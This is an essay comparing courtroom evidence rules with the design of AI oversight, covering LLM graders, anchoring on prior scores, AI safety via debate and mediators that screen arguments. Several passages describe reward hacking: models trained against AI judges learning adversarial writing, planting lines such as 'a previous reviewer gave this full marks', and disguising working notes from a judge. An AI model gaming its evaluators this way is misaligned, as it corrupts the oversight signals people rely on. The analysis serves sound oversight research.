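# Separating rulings on evidence from fact-finding in AI judging and debate

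## Ruling on evidence and finding facts, in court and in AI oversight

At a jury trial, the judge rules on what evidence may come in, and the jury decides what happened, ideally without hearing what the judge has kept out. AI oversight, the work of checking what AI systems produce and do, relies more and more on language models that grade answers, and researchers have proposed debates between models as a further check. Usually a single evaluator reads whatever the system supplies and gives a verdict. The question here is whether AI oversight should divide the work as courts do, so that the evaluator never sees material that a separate gatekeeper has excluded.

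A company might use one language model to write summaries and a second to grade them from 0 to 5. It releases summaries that score 4.0 or more and sends the rest back for revision, after which the second model grades the new versions. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment modelled on this kind of workflow. In one condition, the grader's prompt contained the task, the answer and the grading rubric. In another, it also contained a short block of metadata with the attempt number, a note that the submission was a revision, and a "Prior score" below 4. The researchers drew that score at random, regardless of the answer's quality, and did not tell the grader. Adding the block lowered the average score given by seven of the eight models tested.

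One remedy is to warn the grader. In part of the experiment, the researchers told it to use the rubric alone and to "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata." The other is to delete the block, which Kapetanovic and colleagues regard as the direct safeguard wherever the workflow permits it. Deleting a random number loses no information about the draft, but deleting a real earlier score is harder to justify because it carries some information about the earlier draft. The researchers also cite work in which earlier scores helped human raters with noisy individual ratings to calibrate. Someone therefore has to decide whether the grader should see the score at all, and that decision is separate from judging how good the summary is.

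### Terms

Lawyers already have words for most of this. Below, "trial judge" means a judge in a court, and "AI judge" means a language model that scores an answer or decides between competing answers.

| Term | Meaning | In a court | In an AI pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | Whether the fact-finder may consider an item at all | A trial judge bars a confession that the police obtained by force | The designers rule that earlier scores may not enter the AI judge's prompt |
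| Weight | How far an admitted item should move the decision | Jurors half believe an eyewitness because the street was dark | An AI judge treats one wrong date as a minor fault in a long answer |
| Gatekeeper | The person, model or program that rules on admissibility | The trial judge | A filter that strips metadata from the prompt |
| Fact-finder | The person or model that decides the disputed question from the admitted evidence | The jury | The AI judge that gives the score |
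| Withholding | Keeping an excluded item from the fact-finder, who never sees it | The jury never learns of the confession | The AI judge receives the summary without the earlier score |
| Instruction to disregard | Telling a fact-finder who has already seen an item to ignore it entirely | A witness blurts out the confession and the trial judge tells the jury to ignore it | The prompt shows the earlier score beside a warning to ignore it |

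A limiting instruction is narrower than an instruction to disregard because it permits one use of an item of evidence and forbids another. For example, a judge may let jurors use a witness's old conviction only to decide whether to believe the witness. Residual influence is the effect an item still has on a decision after an instruction to disregard it.

Even professionals blur the line between admissibility and weight. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the US federal rules, reports that many courts and litigants had been treating the requirements for admitting expert testimony as questions of weight, a problem that helped bring about an amendment in 2023. The practical result of that mistake is that doubtful material reaches the jury, on the theory that jurors can discount it. An AI pipeline makes the same bet when its designers put everything into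 the prompt and trust the model to sort it out. (Whether courts should admit evidence that AI systems generate is a different question, on which the committee held back a proposed rule in May 2026 and on which, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are edging toward shelving the project.)

### How AI judges work

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the operation of an AI judge as a single line:

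E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the material to evaluate and C is the context, often a prompt template and sometimes the history of a conversation. The symbol ⊕ joins the two in whatever order the designer chooses. P is the language model, which generates text piece by piece from everything before it, and E is the resulting evaluation. The rubric, the answer, an earlier score and an instruction to ignore that score all reach the model as parts of one text, so the instruction does not remove the score from what the model reads.

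The AI judge's evaluation E may be a score, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, an answer to a yes-or-no question, a pick of the better of two answers, or a choice from a list. Some designers also let the judge call a tie between two answers, and some ask whether the tied answers are both good or both bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a variant in which the judge rates the response against a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the model's own knowledge may be unreliable.

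What an AI judge sees depends largely on who built the check. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), general-purpose AI judges usually see the user's prompt and the answer, and sometimes a rubric or a reference answer. Checks on whether an answer is faithful to its sources also include the sources. Standard templates have no place for the standing instructions given to the judged system or for the tools it called. AI judges therefore already work without a good deal of material, in most cases because the template has no place for it and not because anyone ruled it inadmissible.

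The verdict then has consequences. It may work as a gate, like the 4.0 threshold above, or as a training signal. In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts toward the kinds of output that earn more. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic for a rubric. The AI judge receives the query x, the output o and one criterion c, and answers True or False. The reward is

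r(x, o | c, w) = w · 1[answer is True]

where w is the number of points the criterion is worth and the bracketed term equals 1 for True and 0 for False. A three-point criterion pays three points or nothing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) developed a framework for training models on checklists of this kind, and the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a system for writing research reports whose main source of reward, in one stage of training, is an AI judge built for the purpose.

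Mistakes in judging therefore affect more than a single verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions under five different AI judges, and the results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. A model can also learn to exploit its AI judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against AI judges did well on a public benchmark by learning an adversarial way of writing. If a line such as "a previous reviewer gave this full marks" raises scores, training gives the model an incentive to write it. An earlier score left in the prompt by accident is a smaller problem, since nobody is optimizing it.

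### Debate

Scoring an answer directly works only if the evaluator can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method for questions that are too hard for that. Two AI systems argue before a human who knows less than they do:

1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements.
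4. The human reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which system won.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each system tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the human's mind. The human sees only one line of argument from a much larger tree of possible ones, not a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali.

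The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues present as something to test in each setting. If the claim holds, they hope that the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, in which a simple, fast procedure stands in for the human. Alone, the procedure can answer only questions that are easy to compute (the class P). If it checks a solution from one powerful system, it can answer questions whose solutions are easy to verify (NP). If it referees a debate of many rounds between two perfect players, it can answer questions in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger, which includes perfect play in any game of reasonable length.

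Human time is expensive, so under the proposal machine-learning models also learn to predict the human's decisions and judge most of the debates. In those debates the fact-finder is an AI too, and its verdict is a training reward.

In a debate, the debaters choose what to show the human, and no one screens it first. The main protection against a misleading statement is the other side's reply, which arrives after the human has read the statement. Irving and colleagues recognized part of this problem. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the human already believes, Bob may be unable to change the human's mind. Under their rules a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, but they concede that a human might go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown another point to be misleading. The remedies they suggest include majority votes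 among several humans, training, and clearer instructions, all of which still let the human see the statement. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute sketched the argument a developer might make that a system trained by debate is safe. One assumption the argument needs is "good human input", meaning that the human decisions behind the reward, or simulations of them, must favor correct answers reliably enough. If inadmissible material can sway the fact-finder, that assumption is at risk, however well the debaters play.

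### O'Keefe's proposal

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, pointed out in a post on debate and evidence law that courts have long experience with the same problem. Trials are among the few debates in which the stakes are high, a human decides, and detailed rules limit what each side may present. Parliamentary debates and election campaigns also have high stakes, but speakers face fewer restraints and theater matters more. Courts admit relevant evidence by default, and O'Keefe traces many of the exceptions to the fallibility of fact-finders. Some relevant evidence is so unfairly prejudicial that a fact-finder is more likely to reach the truth without it. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tends to sway a decision more than its value as evidence warrants, or on an improper basis.

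O'Keefe treats the list of exceptions as a guide to the kinds of argument that tend to mislead people. The post also offers two ways the rules could shape the debate itself. Developers could train the debaters not to make certain arguments, or a mediator could remove arguments that break the rules before the final judge sees them.

Only the mediator screens arguments before they reach the fact-finder. If the debaters are instead trained to restrain themselves and the training fails, the fact-finder sees any improper argument they make. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases (2026)* relies on instructions, a lighter version of training. Two language models accuse different suspects in a detective story and are told to bring in no outside evidence and to offer nothing new in rebuttal. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) is closer to the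 mediator design. It withholds the debaters' assigned personas from the model that decides each exchange, so that the verdicts depend on the arguments and not on who made them. This withholding follows a fixed rule and requires no judgment about individual items. O'Keefe's mediator would have a harder job, because it would have to read each argument and decide whether it breaks a rule, and the debaters may be more capable than both the mediator and the final judge.

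A commenter on the post questioned whether evidence rules had evolved toward truth. The commenter argued that the rules might have come to serve the legal system's other purposes, whose relation to truth is complicated, and that the people who changed them could have been wrong about which evidence leads to bad verdicts. O'Keefe replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated goal and that their content mostly fits it. The bar for relevance is very low, the parties can demand more from each other before trial than they can use at trial, and most of the exceptions make sense given that people update their beliefs imperfectly. The legal system pursues its other goals mainly outside evidence law, for example through time limits on lawsuits. O'Keefe granted that some evidence rules serve other goals, such as the privilege that protects communications between lawyer and client, but added that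 courts read these rules narrowly because they work against truth-finding.

The reply is persuasive about the purpose of the rules, but it answers the commenter's last point less well. A rule meant to help find the truth can still rest on a wrong guess about how jurors think, and testing that guess takes experiments. If the rules do fit the weaknesses of human jurors, an AI judge with different weaknesses may need different rules. The stronger part of O'Keefe's proposal is its structure, which puts a mediator in front of the final judge. The mediator could enforce whatever rules the research supports.

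### Three arrangements

The earlier score can reach or miss the AI judge in three ways, and each has a counterpart in court.

**One evaluator rules on evidence and finds facts.** The AI judge sees the score and decides whether to consider it. Similarly, a judge who rules a confession inadmissible in a trial without a jury must then decide guilt as if the confession did not exist.

**One evaluator is told to disregard the score.** Someone else has already ruled the score out, but the evaluator sees the score along with the ruling. The instruction adds only one sentence to a prompt, and it is sometimes the only option left, as when a witness has already spoken or a debater has already made the argument.

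When two evaluators are used with withholding, a gatekeeper sees everything and gives the second evaluator only what it admits. A few lines of code can withhold an earlier score, but the gatekeeper must be a person or a model to withhold a misleading argument in a debate.

The first two depend on the evaluator's ability to set aside something it has seen. If residual influence is small, a separate gatekeeper uses more resources for little benefit. If it is large, withholding the evidence has an advantage that better-worded instructions may not match. Unlike a limiting instruction, however, withholding cannot allow an item's proper use while forbidding its improper one, unless the designers assign the two uses to different evaluators.

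A gatekeeper can also exclude too much, and the fact-finder will have difficulty noticing. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house and replied that its sources did not settle the matter. An AI judge that saw only this careful-sounding answer found no fault in it in three runs. When shown the sources, the judge pointed to the price range they contained. On one benchmark, the best AI judge without the source scored 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and the worst one with the source scored 0.775. In another test, a system revised its work using feedback from an AI judge that could not see the task, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When the system was simply told to revise, the share was 87%.

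In the same experiments, when the researchers placed a correct reference summary beside the original news article, the AI judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. A gatekeeper that admitted everything true and relevant would have let the judge see that summary.

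## How courts divide the two jobs, and why

A US federal trial judge can keep evidence from the jury even if it is true and relevant. Under Rule 402 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which have been in force since 1975, relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a federal statute or another rule provides otherwise. Much of the rest of the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) consists of exceptions, which the judge applies.

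### One conviction on its way to the jury

In 1993 officers arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a fight that involved at least one gunshot. Federal prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a firearm in a violent crime, and possessing a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. The earlier crime was an assault that caused serious injury. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much the jury should have heard about that conviction.

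Old Chief had offered to concede that he had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, as long as nobody told the jury what the crime was. The prosecutor refused, and the trial judge admitted the full record, including the victim's name and the five-year sentence. The jury convicted Old Chief on every count.

Under Rule 401, an item is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. In symbols, item E is relevant to fact F if P(F | E) ≠ P(F). Old Chief argued that the name of his crime failed this test. The Court disagreed, because the record of his conviction helped prove that the law barred him from possessing guns. His offer to concede the point did not make the record irrelevant, since evidence can be relevant to a fact that nobody disputes.

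Rule 404 limits how a jury may use such a record. The prosecution may not use an earlier crime to show that a defendant has a bad character and acted on it, but it may use the same crime to prove something else, such as motive, intent or identity. Here the prosecution had to prove the earlier conviction as part of the gun charge. The jurors therefore had the record for a lawful purpose, but it could easily mislead them on the assault charge they were also deciding.

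The dispute was over Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its probative value, meaning its value as proof. The Court saw two ways an old conviction can mislead jurors. They may reason that someone who committed one assault probably committed another, or they may convict despite being unsure of guilt because they think a bad person deserves punishment. The Court also told trial judges to compare a piece of evidence with the available substitutes. Old Chief's concession proved the same element with none of the risk, so the Court held, by five votes to four, that the judge should have excluded the record. A gatekeeper for an AI judge could also look for substitutes, for example by passing on an earlier reviewer's note that a date was wrong instead of the reviewer's score.

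The balance changes when a lawyer uses a conviction to attack a witness's honesty. Rule 609 then sets several different tests:

| Conviction | When the jury may hear of it |
|---|---|
| Serious crime, witness who is not a criminal defendant | Unless unfair prejudice or another Rule 403 danger substantially outweighs probative value |
| Serious crime, criminal defendant who testifies | Only if probative value outweighs the prejudice to the defendant |
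| Crime of dishonesty or false statement, any witness | Always, with no balancing |
| Any of these, more than ten years after conviction or release | Only if probative value substantially outweighs prejudice |

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules found that many courts had misapplied the test for admitting a testifying defendant's past convictions, letting in convictions that were inflammatory or similar to the crime charged. Appeals rarely correct the mistake, because a defendant who doesn't testify cannot appeal the ruling, so even experienced judges can misapply the test for decades. The committee wants a stricter test, under which a conviction's probative value must *substantially* outweigh its prejudicial effect. A September report to the Judicial Conference (2026), which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended the change.

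The judge who makes these rulings sees more than the jury will. Under Rule 104(a), a judge deciding whether something is admissible need not follow the evidence rules, except those on privilege. The judge can read the whole conviction record, or rely on hearsay about it, to decide whether jurors should see any of it. The party offering the item must usually show that the facts making it admissible are more likely true than not. The Supreme Court set that standard in 1987, and the Advisory Committee now proposes to write it into the rule.

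Rule 103(d) requires the judge to run the trial, as far as practicable, so that nobody suggests inadmissible evidence to the jury "by any means," including a lawyer's question. When a hearing is about whether a confession is admissible, Rule 104(c) requires the judge to hold it where the jury cannot hear. If the judge excludes evidence, the party who offered it can describe it for the record so that an appeals court can review the ruling. An AI gatekeeper would need a similar log of what it excludes.

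If the judge admits an item for one purpose only, Rule 105 requires a limiting instruction when a party asks for one. The judge at Old Chief's trial gave a confused instruction. It told jurors to consider his prior conviction only in deciding whether to believe his testimony, and not as evidence of guilt, but Old Chief never testified. The jury convicted him of the gun charge, even though jurors who took the rest of the instruction literally could not have found that he was a felon and would have had to acquit him.

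### Where the division blurs

Suppose a prosecutor offers a threatening letter to show that the person it was addressed to acted out of fear. The letter is evidence of this only if that person read it. Lawyers call this conditional relevance. Under Rule 104(b), the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that the person read the letter, and the jury then decides whether the person did.

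The Advisory Committee wants to drop the concept of conditional relevance. It argues that all relevance depends on some condition, and that some courts have mistaken ordinary admissibility requirements for "conditions" and applied the weaker test to them. Under its proposal, a judge would ask whether the fact-finder could reasonably find any given item of evidence relevant. *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026) describes the concept as on life support rather than dead. The public can comment on the proposal until February 15, 2027 (U.S. Courts, 2026).

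Letting jurors decide whether anyone read the letter is fairly safe, because if they decide nobody did, they have no reason to use it. Leaving a confession to them is riskier, because they may decide that the police forced it out of a suspect and still believe it.

New York once left that problem to juries. In 1960, Nathan Jackson robbed a Brooklyn hotel and fatally shot a policeman, who also shot him. An assistant district attorney questioned Jackson in the hospital, after he had lost about half a liter of blood and immediately after staff had given him two drugs. Jackson admitted firing first. Under the state's rules, the judge excluded a confession only if it could not be voluntary under any circumstances. In closer cases, the jury heard the confession and decided whether it was voluntary. If the jury found that it wasn't, they had to ignore it when deciding guilt.

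The U.S. Supreme Court held this procedure unconstitutional in *Jackson v. Denno* (1964). The justices thought that jurors who believed the confession might be readier to find it voluntary, and that jurors who found it involuntary might still hold it against Jackson. He was entitled to a hearing on voluntariness before someone other than the jury that decided his guilt. The justices approved two other procedures, which *The Role of a Trial Jury* also describes. Under the orthodox rule, the judge alone decides whether a confession was voluntary. Under the Massachusetts rule, the judge decides first, and a jury that hears the confession may still reject it as involuntary. The fact-finder may therefore reconsider admissibility, but only after an independent gatekeeper has ruled on it.

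With expert testimony, the overlap runs the other way, and the judge does some of the jury's work. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to make sure that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. They might ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether it has been through peer review, how often the technique errs, what standards control its use and how widely scientists accept it. Under Rule 702 as it now stands, the party offering an expert must show four things to be more likely than not:

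1. The expertise will help the fact-finder.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A juror weighing the expert's opinion would ask much the same questions. Rule 104(e) lets the other side attack an admitted expert in front of the jury, so judge and jury may examine the same weakness in turn. If the expert is a party's only proof on an essential point, excluding the expert can end the case. The families in *Daubert*, who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, eventually lost this way without reaching a jury. O'Keefe's mediator would have similar power in a debate between AI systems, because a mediator that removes arguments that seem unsound has already judged part of the debate.

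### Three reasons to exclude

Some evidence is unreliable. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as proof that it is true. It can be unreliable because the other side usually cannot cross-examine the speaker in front of the jury. The rules still let in many hearsay statements made in circumstances that suggest reliability, such as words spoken under the stress of a startling event, or routine business records. Rule 702 addresses the reliability of expert testimony.

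This reason also applies to AI oversight, since an AI judge often reads quotations from sources it cannot question. A gatekeeper helps most when it has more information than the judge. If the gatekeeper can look up a quotation and finds that a debater invented it, removing the quotation does little harm. A gatekeeper that has only the same text as the judge has no clear advantage, and could flag the quotation as doubtful instead of removing it.

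Other evidence is sound, but fact-finders give it too much weight. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a 1948 opinion, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in Old Chief's case, that courts exclude evidence of a defendant's bad character because it is said to "weigh too much with the jury," not because it is irrelevant. This tendency to overweight sound evidence is the most important reason for a separate gatekeeper in AI oversight. But the courts' particular rules may not carry over, since a language model may give too much weight to an earlier score and be less swayed by a gruesome photograph.

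Courts also exclude some evidence for policy reasons unrelated to whether it is true. They protect lawyer-client privilege, and they suppress the results of many illegal searches, even when the evidence is reliable, to discourage the police from making them. Rule 407 stops an injured person from using later repairs to prove negligence, so that owners aren't afraid to make repairs. These exclusions can make verdicts less accurate, and they carry over least well to a system whose purpose is accurate judging. Developers may still want a few. They might keep users' private data from an AI judge, or stop a judge that sets training rewards from reading a model's working notes, so that the model has no incentive to disguise them.

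A coerced confession is unreliable and contrary to policy. Under *Jackson v. Denno*, a conviction that rests on one violates the Constitution even if the confession is true and other evidence would have been enough to convict, so better fact-finding would not remove the policy objection.

### When jurors have already heard it

American courts presume that jurors follow instructions. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* traces the presumption to an 1880 Supreme Court decision. It calls Rule 105 the most powerful of the evidence rules because it can justify admitting almost anything, since a lawyer can answer most objections by offering an instruction. The presumption is still in force, and Thomas (2023) relied on it in *Samia v. United States* and gave examples of its reach. Jurors may, for instance, hear a statement that police took from a suspect without the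 required warnings, as long as the judge tells them to use it only to assess the suspect's credibility.

Many judges have doubted that limiting instructions work. In the Second Circuit's *Nash v. United States* (1932), Judge Learned Hand wrote that such an instruction requires of jurors "a mental gymnastic which is beyond, not only their powers, but anybody's else." Justice Jackson later called the assumption behind these instructions "unmitigated fiction." Hand nevertheless thought that the instruction probably helped the search for truth, because it got useful evidence around the exclusionary rules and in front of the jury.

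The Supreme Court drew a different conclusion in a robbery case. George Bruton and William Evans stood trial together for an armed postal robbery. A postal inspector testified that Evans had confessed and said Bruton took part. Evans did not testify, so Bruton's lawyer could not cross-examine him. The judge told the jurors to use the confession against Evans but not against Bruton. They convicted both men.

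In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), Justice Brennan wrote the majority opinion overturning Bruton's conviction. He accepted that jurors can often follow an instruction to disregard evidence, but he treated Evans's confession as different because it was devastating to Bruton, came from an accomplice with a motive to shift the blame, and had never been tested by cross-examination. He also quoted a California judge, Roger Traynor, on why jurors would struggle to follow the instruction. They would have to accept that Evans committed the robbery with Bruton while ignoring the conclusion that Bruton committed it with Evans. One alternative was to try the men separately, so that the jury deciding Bruton's guilt never heard the confession.

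Courts later looked for something less burdensome than a second trial. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a confession that prosecutors had edited to remove every reference to the other defendant, with a limiting instruction added. In 1998 it rejected a confession that replaced the name with a blank or the word "deleted," because the edit was too obvious. In *Samia*, an agent testified that the man who confessed had described "the other person he was with" pulling the trigger. The Court allowed the testimony, even though prosecutors had already told the jury that Adam Samia was the shooter in the van. Editing has the same weakness in an AI pipeline. A filter might delete a low earlier score but leave the note that the draft is a revision, and an AI judge could guess from the note that an earlier reviewer had found the draft inadequate.

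Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* disputes this pessimism about instructions, arguing that they probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others. Sklansky thinks the belief that they never work has led courts to tolerate senseless instructions and to neglect when instructions fail. The instruction in Old Chief's trial supports this complaint. Experiments are a better guide to how often jurors obey instructions than the opinions of judges on either side.

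### Courts in which one body does both jobs

US judges also try many cases without a jury, ruling on the evidence and deciding the facts themselves. The duties in Rules 103(d) and 104(c) to keep matters from the jury don't apply in these trials. Appeals courts generally presume that the judge ignored any inadmissible evidence, and in 1981 one of them called excluding evidence for unfair prejudice in a trial without a jury "a useless procedure." The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, whom Sklansky quotes, thought that exclusionary rules often mean little in such trials, because professionals too find it hard to disregard what they have learned, or to "unbite" the apple of knowledge.

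German criminal courts have no separate jury. In more serious cases, professional judges sit with two lay judges, and all of them deliberate and vote together on guilt and sentence. The court must investigate the truth itself, and it weighs the evidence without fixed rules about how much each kind is worth. It may look into a defendant's earlier convictions as far as they matter to the decision. Because the same panel also decides the sentence, it will often know the defendant's record before it votes on guilt.

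Germany excludes evidence mainly by forbidding the court to use it. For instance, a court may not use a statement that interrogators obtained by ill-treatment or deception, even if the accused agrees. The judges might know what the statement contained, but they must reach their verdict without it. They must also give written reasons, which a higher court can review, so it is risky to rely openly on forbidden evidence. However, a judge can still be influenced by a statement and leave it out of the reasons. Asking an AI judge to explain its score offers the same partial protection.

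In German courts, the verdict is supposed to rest only on what happened at the hearing. The presiding judge normally prepares by reading the investigators' file, but the court generally withholds it from the lay judges. The lay judges therefore first encounter the evidence at the hearing, although they deliberate with a colleague who has read the file.

### Does exclusion depend on having a jury?

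James Bradley Thayer, an American scholar whose treatise on evidence appeared in 1898, thought judges developed the exclusionary rules because they did not trust untrained jurors with certain kinds of evidence. On this view, a court that replaces its jury with professionals can do without most of the rules.

Damaška's *Evidence Law Adrift* (1997) identifies three features of trials that support the rules of evidence. The division between judge and jury lets the judge keep evidence from the jury. The trial is held in one continuous stretch, so surprising evidence may arrive too late for anyone to check it. The parties control the evidence, which gives each side a reason to present it selectively. Damaška thought that all of these features were weakening. An AI debate can have all three if a mediator screens material before the final judge sees it, the exchange runs without a break, and debaters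 with a stake in the outcome choose the material. A company grading summaries has less need of such rules, since it can stop and look something up.

Frederick Schauer argued in a 2006 article that abolishing the jury would not require abolishing evidence law. The jury may explain where the rules came from, but judges have many of the same weaknesses as jurors. Legal systems also use rules to constrain expert decision-makers in other areas where case-by-case judgment would produce more mistakes. By the same argument, the decision to withhold information from an AI judge should depend more on the errors it makes than on its expertise. For example, if a capable AI judge still drifts toward an earlier score, that could justify hiding the score from it.

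The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to abolish most of the rules excluding evidence. When his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* appeared in 1827, English courts refused to hear the parties to a civil case, or any witness with a financial interest in the result, because they might lie. Bentham argued that courts should question such witnesses closely instead of refusing to hear them. If the only honest witness had money at stake, the rule let the wrongdoer win. Bentham would have excluded evidence that was irrelevant, redundant, or not worth the expense, delay and distress of hearing it. Decision-makers would hear everything else, with cautions about the weaker kinds of evidence, and weigh it for themselves.

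Parliament gradually allowed testimony from people with a stake in the case. It admitted interested witnesses in 1843, most parties to civil cases in 1851 and criminal defendants in 1898. But Bentham's general remedy of cautioning fact-finders works only if they can act on the caution, and Hand and Brennan doubted that they always can.

### What long practice can prove about accuracy

Courts have far more experience with disputed evidence than AI developers do, but they seldom find out whether a verdict was right. They also restrict what anyone can learn from jurors. Under Rule 606(b), a juror may later testify that prejudicial outside information reached the jury, but not about how it affected anyone's vote. Brennan acknowledged that nobody could tell whether Bruton's jurors had ignored the confession.

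A rule of evidence can last a long time without leading to accurate verdicts. For centuries, English courts barred testimony from witnesses with a stake in the case, until Parliament decided that this was a mistake. American juries and German panels have both lasted too, although they treat a defendant's criminal record in nearly opposite ways.

Court practice is better evidence that a divided system can operate at all. Judges hold hearings out of the jury's earshot, find harmless substitutes for prejudicial evidence and keep a record of what they exclude. AI developers could copy these methods.

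Evans, whose confession named Bruton, had his own conviction overturned because the jury should not have heard his confessions at all. He was acquitted at a new trial. The courts had no way to learn which verdict was correct.

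## When leaving out true information can improve a verdict

Bentham wanted courts to hear almost everything and weigh it with care. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never lowers the expected quality of an ideal reasoner's decision, which seems to support Bentham. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

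### Good's theorem

Suppose an AI judge must decide whether an answer is correct, and it can first look at an earlier reviewer's opinion. The reviewer approves 60% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. Based on the rest of the evidence, the answer has a 44% chance of being correct. If the judge doesn't look at the opinion, it should reject the answer, and it will be right 56% of the time. If it looks, it can follow the reviewer's opinion and be right 60% of the time.

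In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz sets out step by step the two quantities that the general proof compares. A_j is a possible decision, E_k is a possible result of looking, and EU(A_j | E_k) is the expected value of the decision given that result.

Deciding now: max_j Σ_k P(E_k) · EU(A_j | E_k)

Looking first: Σ_k P(E_k) · max_j EU(A_j | E_k)

Someone who looks at a result before deciding can pick the best decision for each possible result, while someone who decides without looking must pick one decision for all of them. The person who looks first can't do worse on average, because they can still make the same decision every time. The two do equally well if no result would change the decision.

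The proof assumes that looking at the information uses no resources, and that the reasoner then updates correctly and chooses the option with the highest expected value, by the same standard of value as before. It also assumes that knowing the result doesn't change the value of any decision, and that the choice to look doesn't affect the facts.

Schwarz describes cases in which the last two fail. A reader who enjoys suspense has good reason not to learn who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. In another case, a reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes: $1 in the black box if she expected you to check the weather before choosing, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't check, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do check, you become confident that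 she expected you to and take the black box, which was worth only 50 cents on average when you decided to check. This assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice by its effects. A similar difficulty arises when a debater has learned what an AI judge reads and writes its statements accordingly.

Anyone who wants to exclude true and relevant evidence to improve accuracy has to deny at least one of these assumptions. Lawyers most often deny that fact-finders update correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) considers reasoners who distort the correct probability in a fixed way, regardless of where the evidence came from. It shows that, with one narrow exception, every such reasoner will face some decision that goes better with less informative evidence. An imperfect AI judge of this kind would therefore almost certainly do better without some true information,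 but the theorem does not identify which information.

### When the fact-finder overvalues an item

A fact-finder also needs a probability threshold for its verdict. In *Modeling Relevance*, Lempert (1977) derives one from the regret attached to each kind of mistake. If wrongly finding for the plaintiff is as bad as wrongly finding for the defendant, the fact-finder minimizes expected regret by finding for the plaintiff whenever the probability that the defendant is liable is above 0.5. The same threshold suits an AI judge if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one.

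Evidence moves the odds by multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The reviewer's approval has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Suppose the AI judge gives reviewers' approval too much weight and treats the ratio as 6. The table shows the resulting probability that the answer is correct, for two starting probabilities.

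| Odds from the other evidence | Approval withheld | Approval weighed correctly | Approval overvalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 4:5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

In the first row, an ideal reasoner who saw the approval would still reject the answer. The AI judge accepts it, and withholding the approval prevents this mistake. In the second row, an ideal reasoner would accept the answer, and the AI judge also accepts it, though for a bad reason. Withholding the approval would lead the judge to reject the answer wrongly. The approval and the judge's bias are the same in both rows, so a gatekeeper cannot decide well whether to withhold the approval without some idea of how strong the other evidence is.

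Suppose an item has a true ratio L but a larger perceived ratio M. Withholding it gives the wrong verdict if the odds based on the other evidence lie between 1/L and 1, and showing it gives the wrong verdict if they lie between 1/M and 1/L. In the example, withholding gives the wrong verdict when the other evidence puts the probability between 0.40 and 0.50, and showing does so between 0.14 and 0.40. Outside these ranges, the ruling doesn't change the verdict. The range for showing is wider, but withholding could still cause more wrong verdicts if the other evidence leaves most disputed answers just short of the threshold.

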